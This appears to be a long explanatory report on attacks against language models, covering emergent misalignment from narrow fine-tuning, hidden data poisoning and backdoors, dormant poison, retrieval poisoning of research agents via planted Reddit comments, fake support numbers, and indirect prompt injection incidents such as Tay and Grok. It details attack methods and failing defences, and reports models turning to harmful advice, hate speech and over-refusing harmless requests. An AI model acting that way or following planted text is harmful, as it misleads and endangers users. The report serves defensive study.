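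The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the well-known 20 percent figure comes from eight questions Betley and colleagues picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same kind of insecure code when the request presented it as educational. Flawed code alone is therefore not enough, and it seems to matter that the assistant gives it to someone who has not asked for it.

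Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Training on wrong answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to find by reading the data.

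They also varied the share of wrong answers in a dataset of 6,000. With health advice, misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the answers were subtly wrong. With code it took 75 percent, and the effect was mild. One careless or bribed crowd worker could not contribute nearly that many wrong answers, but an attacker who publishes a whole dataset, or uploads one to a fine-tuning service, easily could. A clinic that trained its chatbot on 1,500 pieces of wrong medical advice would have a serious problem even if the misalignment never spread beyond health advice.

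Corrupt feedback can have the same result. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A score contains much less information than a written example, but the model still became misaligned on subjects well outside its training. The grader was corrupt throughout training, so the experiment does not show how many bad ratings an attacker would need.

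### Why narrow training spreads

The leading explanation is that the model learns to imitate villains, cynics and swindlers from the large amount of pretraining text by and about them. When fine-tuning then rewards bad advice, strengthening one of these characters is an easy way to make bad advice more likely, and this also makes the character's other behaviour more likely.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into potentially interpretable components, to look for components that had become more active after the bad training. The most influential one responded in ordinary text to the speech of morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the bad behaviour in the fine-tuned models. A "bad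 boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the retrained o3-mini models.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did a similar analysis on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening a single component produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the same components, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

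A competing explanation is that narrow training weakens a model's safety training, but this can't account for the whole effect. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for it, since the models that were best aligned at the start worsened the most. However, Wang and colleagues found that training on bad advice misaligned a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training about as much as it misaligned the ordinary version.

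### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication, on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. Since almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety a little, they trained each model separately on insecure code and on secure code and compared the results. Another model scored the answers to 240 prompts. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both of two training runs. These two models each have more than 200 billion parameters. Three other open models showed the effect in one run.

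Smaller models are not necessarily safe. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all of them scored worse for alignment. Part of this drop is unsurprising, because some of the test prompts concern people's safety, which bad medical advice disregards. Seven of the 12 models also became less truthful on general questions, which is clearer evidence that the effect spread beyond medical advice. For clinical use, the medical result matters more than the code result.

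*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports misalignment from narrow training, but small changes in the training data altered the outcome, and the evidence for a stable internal signature was limited. Together, the replications support a real effect, but nobody can yet predict its size from a dataset. This makes it unreliable for an attacker, who can get a more dependable result from a backdoor. It is still a hazard for a developer whose data contains many wrong answers, whether or not an attacker put them there.

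### Poison that filters could not find

Fine-tuning datasets of this size can feasibly be inspected before use. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested the limits of such inspection. Its poisoned datasets looked like collections of short, ordinary answers to everyday requests and never mentioned the target, which was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Models trained on them still expressed a preference for the target. The researchers measured this by asking 50 versions of a question such as who the model's favourite leader was. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

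They tried 11 treatments of the data, including a control that deleted a random tenth of the examples. Two compared word frequencies with those of a normal dataset. Two used a language model as a judge, one without any knowledge of the attack and one with a full description of its method and target. Four looked for statistical outliers. One used a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison, and one had another model paraphrase every answer. The table gives the share of questions on which GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, named the target after training on the treated data.

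| Treatment of the poisoned data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge without knowledge of the attack | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

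The word counts and the judges flagged less than 6 percent of the poisoned Phantom Transfer examples, about the same rate as for clean examples, because no single poisoned example was suspicious. The uninformed versions of both filters did catch every example of a standard backdoor that used an odd trigger word.

Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from their strongest defences as marginal, which understates how well paraphrasing worked. On GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut the Reagan result from 78 to 24 percent, although on the larger GPT-4.1 the drop was only from 80 to 60 percent. The rise for the United Kingdom is probably noise. Still, no treatment stopped the attack on all four targets, and a version with a trigger also worked despite both paraphrasing and the informed judge.

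The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents. Every example was poisoned in most of the experiments, and half were in the version with a trigger. The publisher of a free dataset could poison that much of it, but a crowd worker could not. The researchers suspect that the effect relies on associations with the target that models already share from pretraining. If so, an unknown supplement would be a harder target than Ronald Reagan. The researchers did not test whether human readers would notice the poisoning. They recommend auditing the finished model as well as its data.

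### Changing the training instead of the data

A developer who can't find the poison can still try to keep the model from learning it. The simplest way is to stop training early, because models tend to learn odd examples later than normal ones. In the James Bond experiment, Wan and colleagues cut the attack's success rate from 92.8 to 21.4 percent by training for two passes over the data instead of ten, and lost 4.5 percent in accuracy. They also tried discarding the examples that the model predicted worst. Discarding 6.3 percent of the dataset removed half the poison, but after retraining the attack still succeeded 35.2 percent of the time. If they had chosen the examples with a model trained for six passes, removing the same amount of poison would have required discarding more than half the dataset.

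Early stopping also works against emergent misalignment from insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of seven affected training runs, they could stop before the misalignment appeared and keep at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. OpenAI's service does not give customers access to intermediate versions of a model, so for GPT-4o they lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model. That removed about three quarters of the misalignment. In both cases, the models still learned to write insecure code. If an attacker had planted that code in the training data, early stopping would have prevented the wider misalignment but not the insecure code the attacker wanted. Early stopping failed with medical advice, where no model could keep 90 percent of the training without becoming misaligned.

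Another option is to repair the model afterwards. Wang and colleagues brought a misaligned GPT-4o back to almost normal with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, but the model then remained more likely to write insecure code, so the repair may have hidden part of the problem. The models in *An Emergent Mirage* at first seemed to recover just as quickly, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three mitigations used in production. All three reduced misalignment, but with each, some of it reappeared in certain contexts, including after harmless prompts.

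Backdoors are hard to remove with clean examples alone. In tests reported in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026), one backdoor in Llama 2 still worked 95 percent of the time after further training on 128 clean examples. Kim and Lee propose defensive poisoning, in which the developer also plants backdoors by adding four triggers to the training data, each paired with a string of random words and each in 1 percent of the examples. The model learns to process the attacker's unknown trigger and the developer's known ones in partly the same way. The developer then uses the 128 clean examples to train the model to answer normally when the known triggers appear, which also disables the attacker's trigger.

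Kim and Lee tested a defence against four kinds of trigger that made a model either produce abuse or refuse every request, with 20 percent of the data poisoned. On Llama 2 and a newer model, Qwen3-8B, the attacks succeeded between 36 and 96 percent of the time before the defence and less than 4 percent afterwards. Kim and Lee report that accuracy fell by less than 7 percent, but they measured this against the poisoned model. An unpoisoned Qwen3-8B answered 90 percent of test instructions correctly, compared with 77 to 89 percent for the defended versions.

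The method is also sensitive to the number of defensive triggers. On a smaller model, four triggers almost eliminated the attacks, but with six the attacks succeeded 39 to 97 percent of the time. Kim and Lee think the model had learned a general rule to respond oddly to anything odd in a request. A developer who does not know whether there is an attack, or what its trigger is, has no obvious way to check how many defensive triggers to use.

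### Dormant poison

The clinic might also start from an open model that someone has already poisoned. In *dormant poisoning*, a publisher prepares a model to behave safely on release and turn harmful only after a user fine-tunes it, even on harmless data, so testing the model before fine-tuning would not reveal the poisoning.

Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, propose a method called Lookahead Defense. The publisher has to make the model behave well on release to avoid suspicion, so they use that good behaviour as a standard. Before fine-tuning, the user collects 50 harmful requests, the model's refusals, and a harmless version of each request. At every training step, software works out what the next update would do to the probability of those refusals. It minimises

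L = L_task + μ × average of [max(0, d) + max(0, e)]

where L_task is the ordinary training loss and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The term d is positive if the update would make the refusal of a harmful request less likely than it was on release. The term e is positive if it would make the same refusal more likely in response to the harmless version. An update that does neither carries no penalty.

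Lee and colleagues poisoned three small language models and fine-tuned them on school mathematics. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, on which the attack was strongest, together with four earlier defences:

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.0% | 18.8% | not given |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.5% | 3.2% | 61.6% |
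| SafeDelta | 4.0% | 14.8% | 48.1% |
| Safety-mix | 0.5% | 56.0% | 61.7% |
| Lisa | 1.5% | 21.2% | 64.7% |
| AsFT | 87.0% | 12.8% | 64.6% |
| Lookahead Defense | 1.0% | 7.6% | 62.5% |

Safety-mix, which mixes examples of refusals into the training data, nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then refused more than half of the harmless requests. Patients would soon stop using a clinic's chatbot that did this, so tests of a defense have to measure over-refusal too. Lookahead Defense had the best balance of harmful answers and wrongful refusals on all three models, though not always the best score in mathematics. On OLMo-3-7B, SafeDelta scored 79.9 percent in mathematics, compared with 68.8 percent for Lookahead Defense. SafeDelta also gave no harmful answers on that model, but it had more than twice as many wrongful refusals as Lookahead Defense.

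The researchers also poisoned four models that act as agents. On average, the agents took the harmful action in 65 to 94 percent of tests after ordinary fine-tuning, and in 0 to 14 percent with Lookahead Defense. The defence also helped against two other attacks whose effects were already present when the model was released, although the models still answered up to 12 percent of harmful requests.

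All of these models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the defence would work on larger ones. It also has to be applied by the person doing the fine-tuning, and a customer who wants to remove the refusals would not apply it. Since users can't tell whether a model contains dormant poison, careful users would have to apply the defence to clean models too. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised wrongful refusals on a clean Qwen3-4B from 3.6 to 9.6 percent and lowered the mathematics score from 73.2 to 71.1 percent.

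## False claims planted in search results and document stores

For the supplement seller, retrieval poisoning is quicker than data poisoning, because it works on a model that is already in use.

### From question to answer

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's chatbot whether a supplement is safe to take with insulin. Software turns the question into one or more search queries. To search the clinic's own document store, it converts each query into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that roughly represents the text's meaning, and selects the few passages whose stored embeddings are closest. For web searches, a search engine ranks the results. The software then adds the selected passages to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer.

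A page that calls a supplement safe with insulin is as relevant to a question about combining the two as a page that calls it dangerous, so ranking by relevance will not separate them. The model often has little other information for judging between them, and it usually can't determine who wrote a passage or whether the writer had something to sell. Developers add retrieval so that a model can use facts it never learned, such as a phone number that changed last week or a drug that came out after its training. A model that rejected everything unfamiliar would be useless for such questions.

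### Closed document stores

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of the problem in fixed document stores. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the store that must rank near the top for that question and lead the model to the false answer. With five planted texts per question in a store of millions, the attack succeeded 90 percent of the time. The researchers tried several defences and found none sufficient.

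A large document store offers little protection, because the model reads only the few passages that rank highest. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when the planted texts outnumber the texts with the correct answer among the passages retrieved. If the software gives the model five passages, five planted texts could fill every place.

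PoisonedRAG also assumes that the attacker can write to the store. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, argue that this is often unrealistic when a store is private or its owner vets the contents. The clinic's store would be hard to attack if only its doctors could add documents, but easier if it included suppliers' leaflets or copies of public web pages. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov instead studied pages that anyone can write on.

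### Why research agents keep finding the same pages

The targets were *deep-research agents*, systems that split a question into many web searches, read the results and write a report with cited sources. The searches vary from run to run, so an attacker can't predict them. Reading so many sources might also reduce the influence of any single planted claim.

The researchers gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. They chose topics where people value each other's experience and manipulation could be profitable, such as antivirus software, dating apps and how to cancel a broadband contract. The results therefore don't represent web searches in general.

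Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages that the agents retrieved were *user-generated content*, meaning pages that the public can write on. More than half of these were on Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums known as subreddits. For each page, the researchers calculated how often it came back:

recurrence = questions on a topic for which the agent retrieves the page ÷ all questions on that topic

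In at least 10 of the 11 topics, every system retrieved at least one public page for two or more different questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. STORM and Co-STORM, which use the same search service, shared 37 of these recurring pages, so a comment planted on one of them could reach both systems.

For commercial systems, the researchers could see only the pages cited in the finished reports. Google's Gemini Deep Research drew 12.1 percent of its citations from user-generated content, and 102 of those pages recurred. OpenAI Deep Research cited only three such pages among 748 citations. Zhang and colleagues describe reliance on a few editable pages as common in deep-research systems, but the OpenAI figure suggests that a developer can avoid it, unless the system reads such pages without citing them.

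### Thirteen words on one page

An attacker searches for a topic, notes which public pages keep appearing, and adds a short recommendation to one of them. One well-chosen page may be enough for this attack, whereas Graf and colleagues estimate that an attack on pretraining data takes many thousands.

To avoid posting false recommendations on real websites, the researchers built GEOSTORM, a simulation that sits between the agent and the search service. The agent ran real searches, and GEOSTORM added the planted text to the agent's copy of the targeted page only when that page appeared in the results. The planted text promoted products and businesses that the researchers had invented, so a report could name one only if the agent had read that text.

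In the main test, the agents received only search snippets, the extracts of about 25 words that a search engine shows under each result. The three systems normally get only snippets from Reddit because it blocks their requests for full pages. The planted text was about 13 words long. In one run, a sentence praising an invented restaurant called Sol Azteca led Co-STORM to list it as "highly recommended" among real Mexican restaurants in Austin.

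The overall success rate is the chance that the agent receives the planted text (exposure) multiplied by the chance that the report then names the product. For Co-STORM, with one page altered per topic, the calculation is:

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure) = 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307, or 30.7 percent

| System | Pages retrieved per question | Exposure | Mention, given exposure | Mention overall | Mention overall, full-thread test |
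|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 28.4 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 18.3% |

The success rate over all runs was 22 to 37 percent. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 38 to 51 percent of reports, because it counts only the runs in which the agent received the planted text.

STORM retrieved the most pages, so it retrieved the altered one most often and had the highest overall rate of naming the product. When the researchers altered results from an entire subreddit instead of one page, 51.4 percent of STORM's reports named the product. OmniThink was less susceptible, probably because it writes each section from only the three most similar chunks of text.

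The topic also mattered. STORM recommended an invented roadside assistance company in every run when it received the planted text, but it never recommended an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that the model is more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. An unknown small towing firm is also much more ordinary than an unknown cryptocurrency.

The snippet tests favored the attacker because GEOSTORM put the planted text into the snippet every time the page came up. A real search engine selects which words to show and might leave out a new comment at the bottom of a long thread. The full-thread test, in the last column of the table, avoids this problem. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, on up to three pages per topic. The planted text made up at most 4 percent of what the agents retrieved, yet 18 to 31 percent of the reports named the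 product.

Real moderators might delete such a comment before a search engine indexed it, and the researchers did not measure how often that would happen. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their reports. A stronger model might be less likely to include a product that only one commenter mentions, but the experiment did not test one.

### Supplements with little evidence behind them

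The 11 topics included supplements for building muscle and for losing weight, where the attack almost never started. Few public pages recurred, perhaps because health authorities and other established sites dominate the search results. A clinic's patients would be fairly safe asking common questions like these.

False claims about an obscure compound would pose a greater risk because few reliable sources discuss it, which leaves a *data void* that unreliable sources can fill. After a draft of the Cornell Tech paper attracted press coverage, the moderators of a subreddit on medical supplements said that people were already planting text there to influence AI answers, and they changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues, who cite the news site 404 Media for this account, then ran a second simulation on the subject.

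Researchers collected questions from subreddits such as r/Peptides and r/biohacking in which people asked whether to take something or whether it was safe. They kept only the questions about compounds with little or no authoritative evidence of a benefit, which left 460. The planted text was a short comment by a supposed user who had found the compound disappointing and switched to a nonexistent one.

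Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 of the 460 questions and named the nonexistent compound in 46 reports, or 10 percent. This rate was lower than in the main test mostly because the more varied questions brought up the altered pages less often. When Co-STORM received the text, it named the compound 46.5 percent of the time, nearly as often as it named the invented products in the main test.

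The researchers describe these reports as recommending the fake compound, but they counted any report that contained its name. Their published example says only that some dissatisfied users had switched to it for better results. A patient might still look for the compound and find a seller who had given that name to a real powder.

### Blocking, screening and comparing

The simplest defence is to ignore user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight large platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran all 176 questions through Co-STORM again. The average report cited 12.9 sources instead of 14.9, because the agent ran no extra searches to replace the blocked sources. Another model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

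The researchers still conclude that blocking makes reports worse. They argue that the scores depend mostly on how well the model writes and barely reflect the loss of first-hand accounts. This is plausible for a question about cancelling a contract, where the best evidence may come from a customer who did it last month, but the researchers did not measure the loss. A clinic could reasonably accept that loss, since its patients need medical evidence more than anecdotes. The block also misses some sites that the public can write on, such as a broadband company's customer forum, which some of the paper's example reports cite and which is not among the eight blocked platforms.

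A finer filter would screen each passage for signs of manipulation. A common method measures perplexity, or how improbable a text is, because some older attacks produced garbled text that scored very high. The researchers tested three detectors on 300 genuine snippets containing planted text and 300 clean ones of the same length. They reported AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned snippet above a random clean one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The best detector reached 0.675, and only by treating *low* perplexity as the warning sign. A language model had written the planted text, which was more fluent than real people's comments. A standard filter, which removes high-perplexity text, would therefore have thrown out genuine comments and kept the planted ones.

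A language model could also judge each passage. The researchers calculated that judging only user-generated content would add 7 to 11 percent to the number of model calls, and judging every page would add 33 to 61 percent. The smaller increase is manageable, but nobody tested how accurate the judgments would be. An ordinary customer who praises a product may write much the same sentence as someone paid to praise it, and a strict judge would discard both.

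The last defence they tested looks for anomalies in the finished report. For Co-STORM, the average similarity between a poisoned report and a clean report on the same question was 0.857, where 1 means identical. Clean reports on different questions within a topic had an average similarity of 0.723. The poisoned reports did not stand out, since one invented restaurant in a list of real ones changes very little. But two reports on the same question would be similar anyway, so a fairer comparison would have used two clean reports on the same question. In practice, a defender would also have no clean report for comparison.

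None of these filters checks whether the claim is true. Checking whether Sol Azteca has an address would have immediately shown that it was fake, but a real restaurant with bad food would pass that check.

### Fake support lines

The best-documented use of planted claims outside the laboratory is the fake customer support number. Gizmodo notes that con artists have planted such numbers in Google's search results for years, and that chatbots are the next place for them. A chatbot is a particularly good target because it may give the user a single number instead of a page of links to compare.

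In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, published an investigation of a campaign they named Dark Sourcery. Their system had detected active attacks on 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Wells Fargo, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). The attackers publish thousands of new posts a day containing phone numbers, some of them on government and university websites, and disguise the numbers with emojis and unusual characters to get past spam filters. AI systems can still get the numbers from archived copies after a site deletes a post.

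A customer who calls one of these numbers reaches a professional-sounding call centre, which offers to change the flight or solve the problem and then charges far more than the official fee. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) adds that some operators ask for bank card details. It also reports that, according to the researchers, the information the models look up was hacked, not the models themselves.

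The scammers targeted 374 brands, but chatbots did not necessarily give out a false number for each one. The researchers documented cases in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews gave out false numbers, but neither news account includes the figures needed to judge the scale of the harm: how often this happens, how many people called and how much money they lost.

Google told the researchers that its rewards programme for reporting security flaws doesn't cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed their report because it could not reproduce the results. Globes presents both replies as refusals to take responsibility. Google's reply may reflect the rules of that programme more than the company's view of the problem. OpenAI's reason is weaker, because this kind of attack is expected to work only some of the time. In the Cornell Tech simulation, a successful attack left most reports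 unaffected. Getting the right number once therefore doesn't show that the sources are free of planted claims.

In several tests by Aurascape (2025), a company that sells AI security products, AI systems gave the correct airline phone number while drawing on pages that contained scam numbers. Aurascape treats this as a sign that more false numbers will soon reach users. The systems could equally have been choosing correctly between good and bad sources, and only repeated tests over time could show which explanation is right.

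Other reports are consistent with this pattern but provide little evidence of its extent. *Dial F for Fraud*, by Graphika, a firm that investigates online manipulation, describes an AI-written search summary that promoted a fake Apple Pay support line, which asked callers for sensitive account information. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports a warning from Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, that fake shops are appearing in AI-generated answers. Security firms and scam-checking services have an interest in publicising such threats, but a screenshot of a false number is good evidence regardless of who took it.

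### The false report of Donald Trump's death

In June 2026, Search Assist, a feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo that writes short summaries above the results, stated that President Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June and that Vice President J.D. Vance had also died of the disease. The answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to *Incident 1644* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and it corrected the result.

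The false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies began as a joke on r/poisonai, a subreddit whose members post absurd claims hoping that AI systems will repeat them. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* put the subreddit's membership at 45,000, less than six months after it opened. Tom's Guide also states that the chatbot took its information from Reddit, but the recorded citations don't include Reddit. The story more likely reached the chatbot through WKNA49. Mimikama, a fact-checking site whose account is in the AI Incident Database, reports that WKNA49 picked up the Reddit story and published it as fact. Nobody has established who runs WKNA49 or whether they meant to fool AI systems, their readers or both.

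This looks like retrieval poisoning, although press accounts have described it as data poisoning. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist scans the web for relevant content and bases its answer on what it finds. The company could also correct the result quickly, which would have been much harder if the claim had been in a model's training data.

A screenshot of the answer shows that the user had typed "when did trump die of rabies", and this wording probably helped produce the false answer. No reliable outlet had any reason to publish a page about that, so the question was a data void, and the WKNA49 story matched it closely. Search Assist links to only one or two sources, so there is little chance that another source will contradict the first. Here the second source was a real news organisation that had not reported the claim.

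Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, blames both the coordinated posting and the AI for combining its sources badly. The ABC News citation supports the second cause, but the first is an inference from the subreddit's stated aims and the similarity of the stories. It is unclear how many people saw the answer, and most of them would have known it was false. A made-up side effect of an obscure drug would have been harder to recognise as false.

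### Paid recommendations

Companies may also plant claims to sell products. *Generative engine optimisation* is the practice of writing web content so that AI systems will find, use and cite it. Much of it is harmless, such as when a manufacturer publishes clearer specifications. It becomes abuse when someone pays for comments written to look like the opinions of independent customers, because the chatbot then presents advertising as real customer experience.

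Microsoft (2026) reports that techniques once aimed at search rankings now target AI assistants, to influence which sources they highlight or recommend. Some of the attempts it describes were meant to plant a preference in an assistant's memory so that it would affect later conversations. Microsoft also notes that how well these attempts work varies between platforms and has changed as protections have improved.

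Reddit is an obvious place for marketers to pay for comments because AI systems cite it so often. Zhang and colleagues cite an industry analysis of more than four billion citations, which found that Reddit was the most cited site across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, an AI search engine. In AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), Karin Du Chenne of the market research company Kantar also says Reddit has an above-average influence on this kind of optimisation, because people talk to each other there.

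Marketing agencies openly sell this service. Zhang and colleagues archived two case studies in which agencies credit Reddit campaigns with more sign-ups for a client and better visibility in AI answers. The case studies are good evidence that companies pay for the work, but not that it succeeds, since the agencies wrote them to attract customers. The simulation shows that a planted comment can change a recommendation, but it used invented brands and included no comments from rivals, whereas several sellers may post on the same thread in a real market. Outsiders also can't count how many recommendations come from paid comments, because only the company that runs a commercial chatbot has the records of which passages it retrieved before each answer.

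## Hidden instructions and hostile posts that a live model reads

A planted review or false phone number works if the model accepts it as information, but an indirect prompt injection works only if the model follows instructions in a page it was supposed to summarise.

### One stream of text

NIST compares this weakness to SQL injection, which programmers solved with parameterised queries. These send the site's command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the visitor's text as a command.

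In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text before it, whoever wrote that text. Developers also train chatbots to do what people ask in ordinary sentences, so an ordinary sentence on a web page can work as a command. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate may get an interview by hiding a line that asks the model to approve the CV.

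David C prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy. He thinks language models are confusable by nature, so developers can make prompt injection rarer and less damaging but may never eliminate it.

### The first demonstrations

Until 2023, researchers mostly assumed that the user wrote the hostile prompt. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and showed that an outsider could influence somebody else's conversation. They attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and several applications they built on GPT-4. In its browser sidebar, Bing Chat could read the open page, and it followed instructions there even when the user could not see them.

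Much of NIST's 2024 account of abuse comes from work by Greshake and colleagues, including its examples of models recommending phishing sites, writing false summaries and denying that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, and of injections that spread by e-mail. They also found that the model sometimes searched further for evidence to support the planted instruction, so a user who asked it to justify a false answer could get citations.

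An injection can also arrive in an image, or in text that a user copies from the attacker's website and pastes into a chat. The attacker often had to give only a short description of a goal, because the model could work out how to pursue it.

These were qualitative demonstrations on the systems of 2023. They established that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would work.

### Tay

Strangers' posts can make a chatbot produce harmful output even when they contain no hidden text. In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a young American woman. Fortune (2016) reported at the time that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its speech to each person.

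Microsoft's chatbot Tay was repeating racist messages within hours and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Unlike the attackers in Greshake and colleagues' experiments, these users wrote to the chatbot directly, so the compromised source was the conversation, and they harmed the people who read its replies.

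It is unclear how much Tay learned from the hostile messages and how much it echoed them. If it learned from them, this was also data poisoning. Either way, Tay had no reliable check between what strangers wrote to it and what it published. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, as writing that Tay would return only when the company could "better anticipate malicious intent".

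### Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update containing "deprecated code" (old code that developers are supposed to stop using), which it said made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

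According to xAI's statement, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the update was active for 16 hours and changed software upstream of the bot, but not the underlying language model. xAI also said that an unintended action had given Grok extra instructions. One of these, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, was not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". In ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*, xAI says that Grok gave unethical or controversial opinions as a result "to engage the user".

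By this account, the compromised source was the stream of public posts that Grok read before replying. xAI's own software and instructions made Grok more likely to adopt the views expressed in those posts, so the posts did not have to contain orders. Nobody has shown that anyone wrote them with Grok in mind, so this may not have been an attack. An attacker could have exploited the same flaw by posting extremist comments in a thread and asking Grok to join in.

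Grok lacked an adequate check on its replies before they appeared. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that xAI said on the day of the incident it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts". The company also deleted posts, suspended the chatbot, removed the old code and restructured the system around it.

xAI had an interest in blaming a brief software error rather than its model. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a change that xAI made to Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, which told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. She concludes that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it collects probably all contributed. That seems more plausible than a fault in the surrounding software alone. Even if the update set off the incident,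 a model with robust safety training would not have praised Hitler because of an instruction to be blunt.

### How common injections are on the web

Two large surveys have looked for injections on the public web, though neither covers much social media. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so they checked the 27,860 matches and found that 12,075 were real instructions to machines. These appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

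Site operators placed 81 percent of the injections on their own sites. Another 18 percent were in material that people had published on someone else's platform, such as job advertisements, and only 2 percent were in comments and similar posts.

Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 injections with two search services that scan internet-connected computers. They sorted the combined collection of 15,387 by apparent purpose, and some injections had more than one:

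| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Preventing the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Revealing that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Promoting a product, website, review or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets or private instructions | 13 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |

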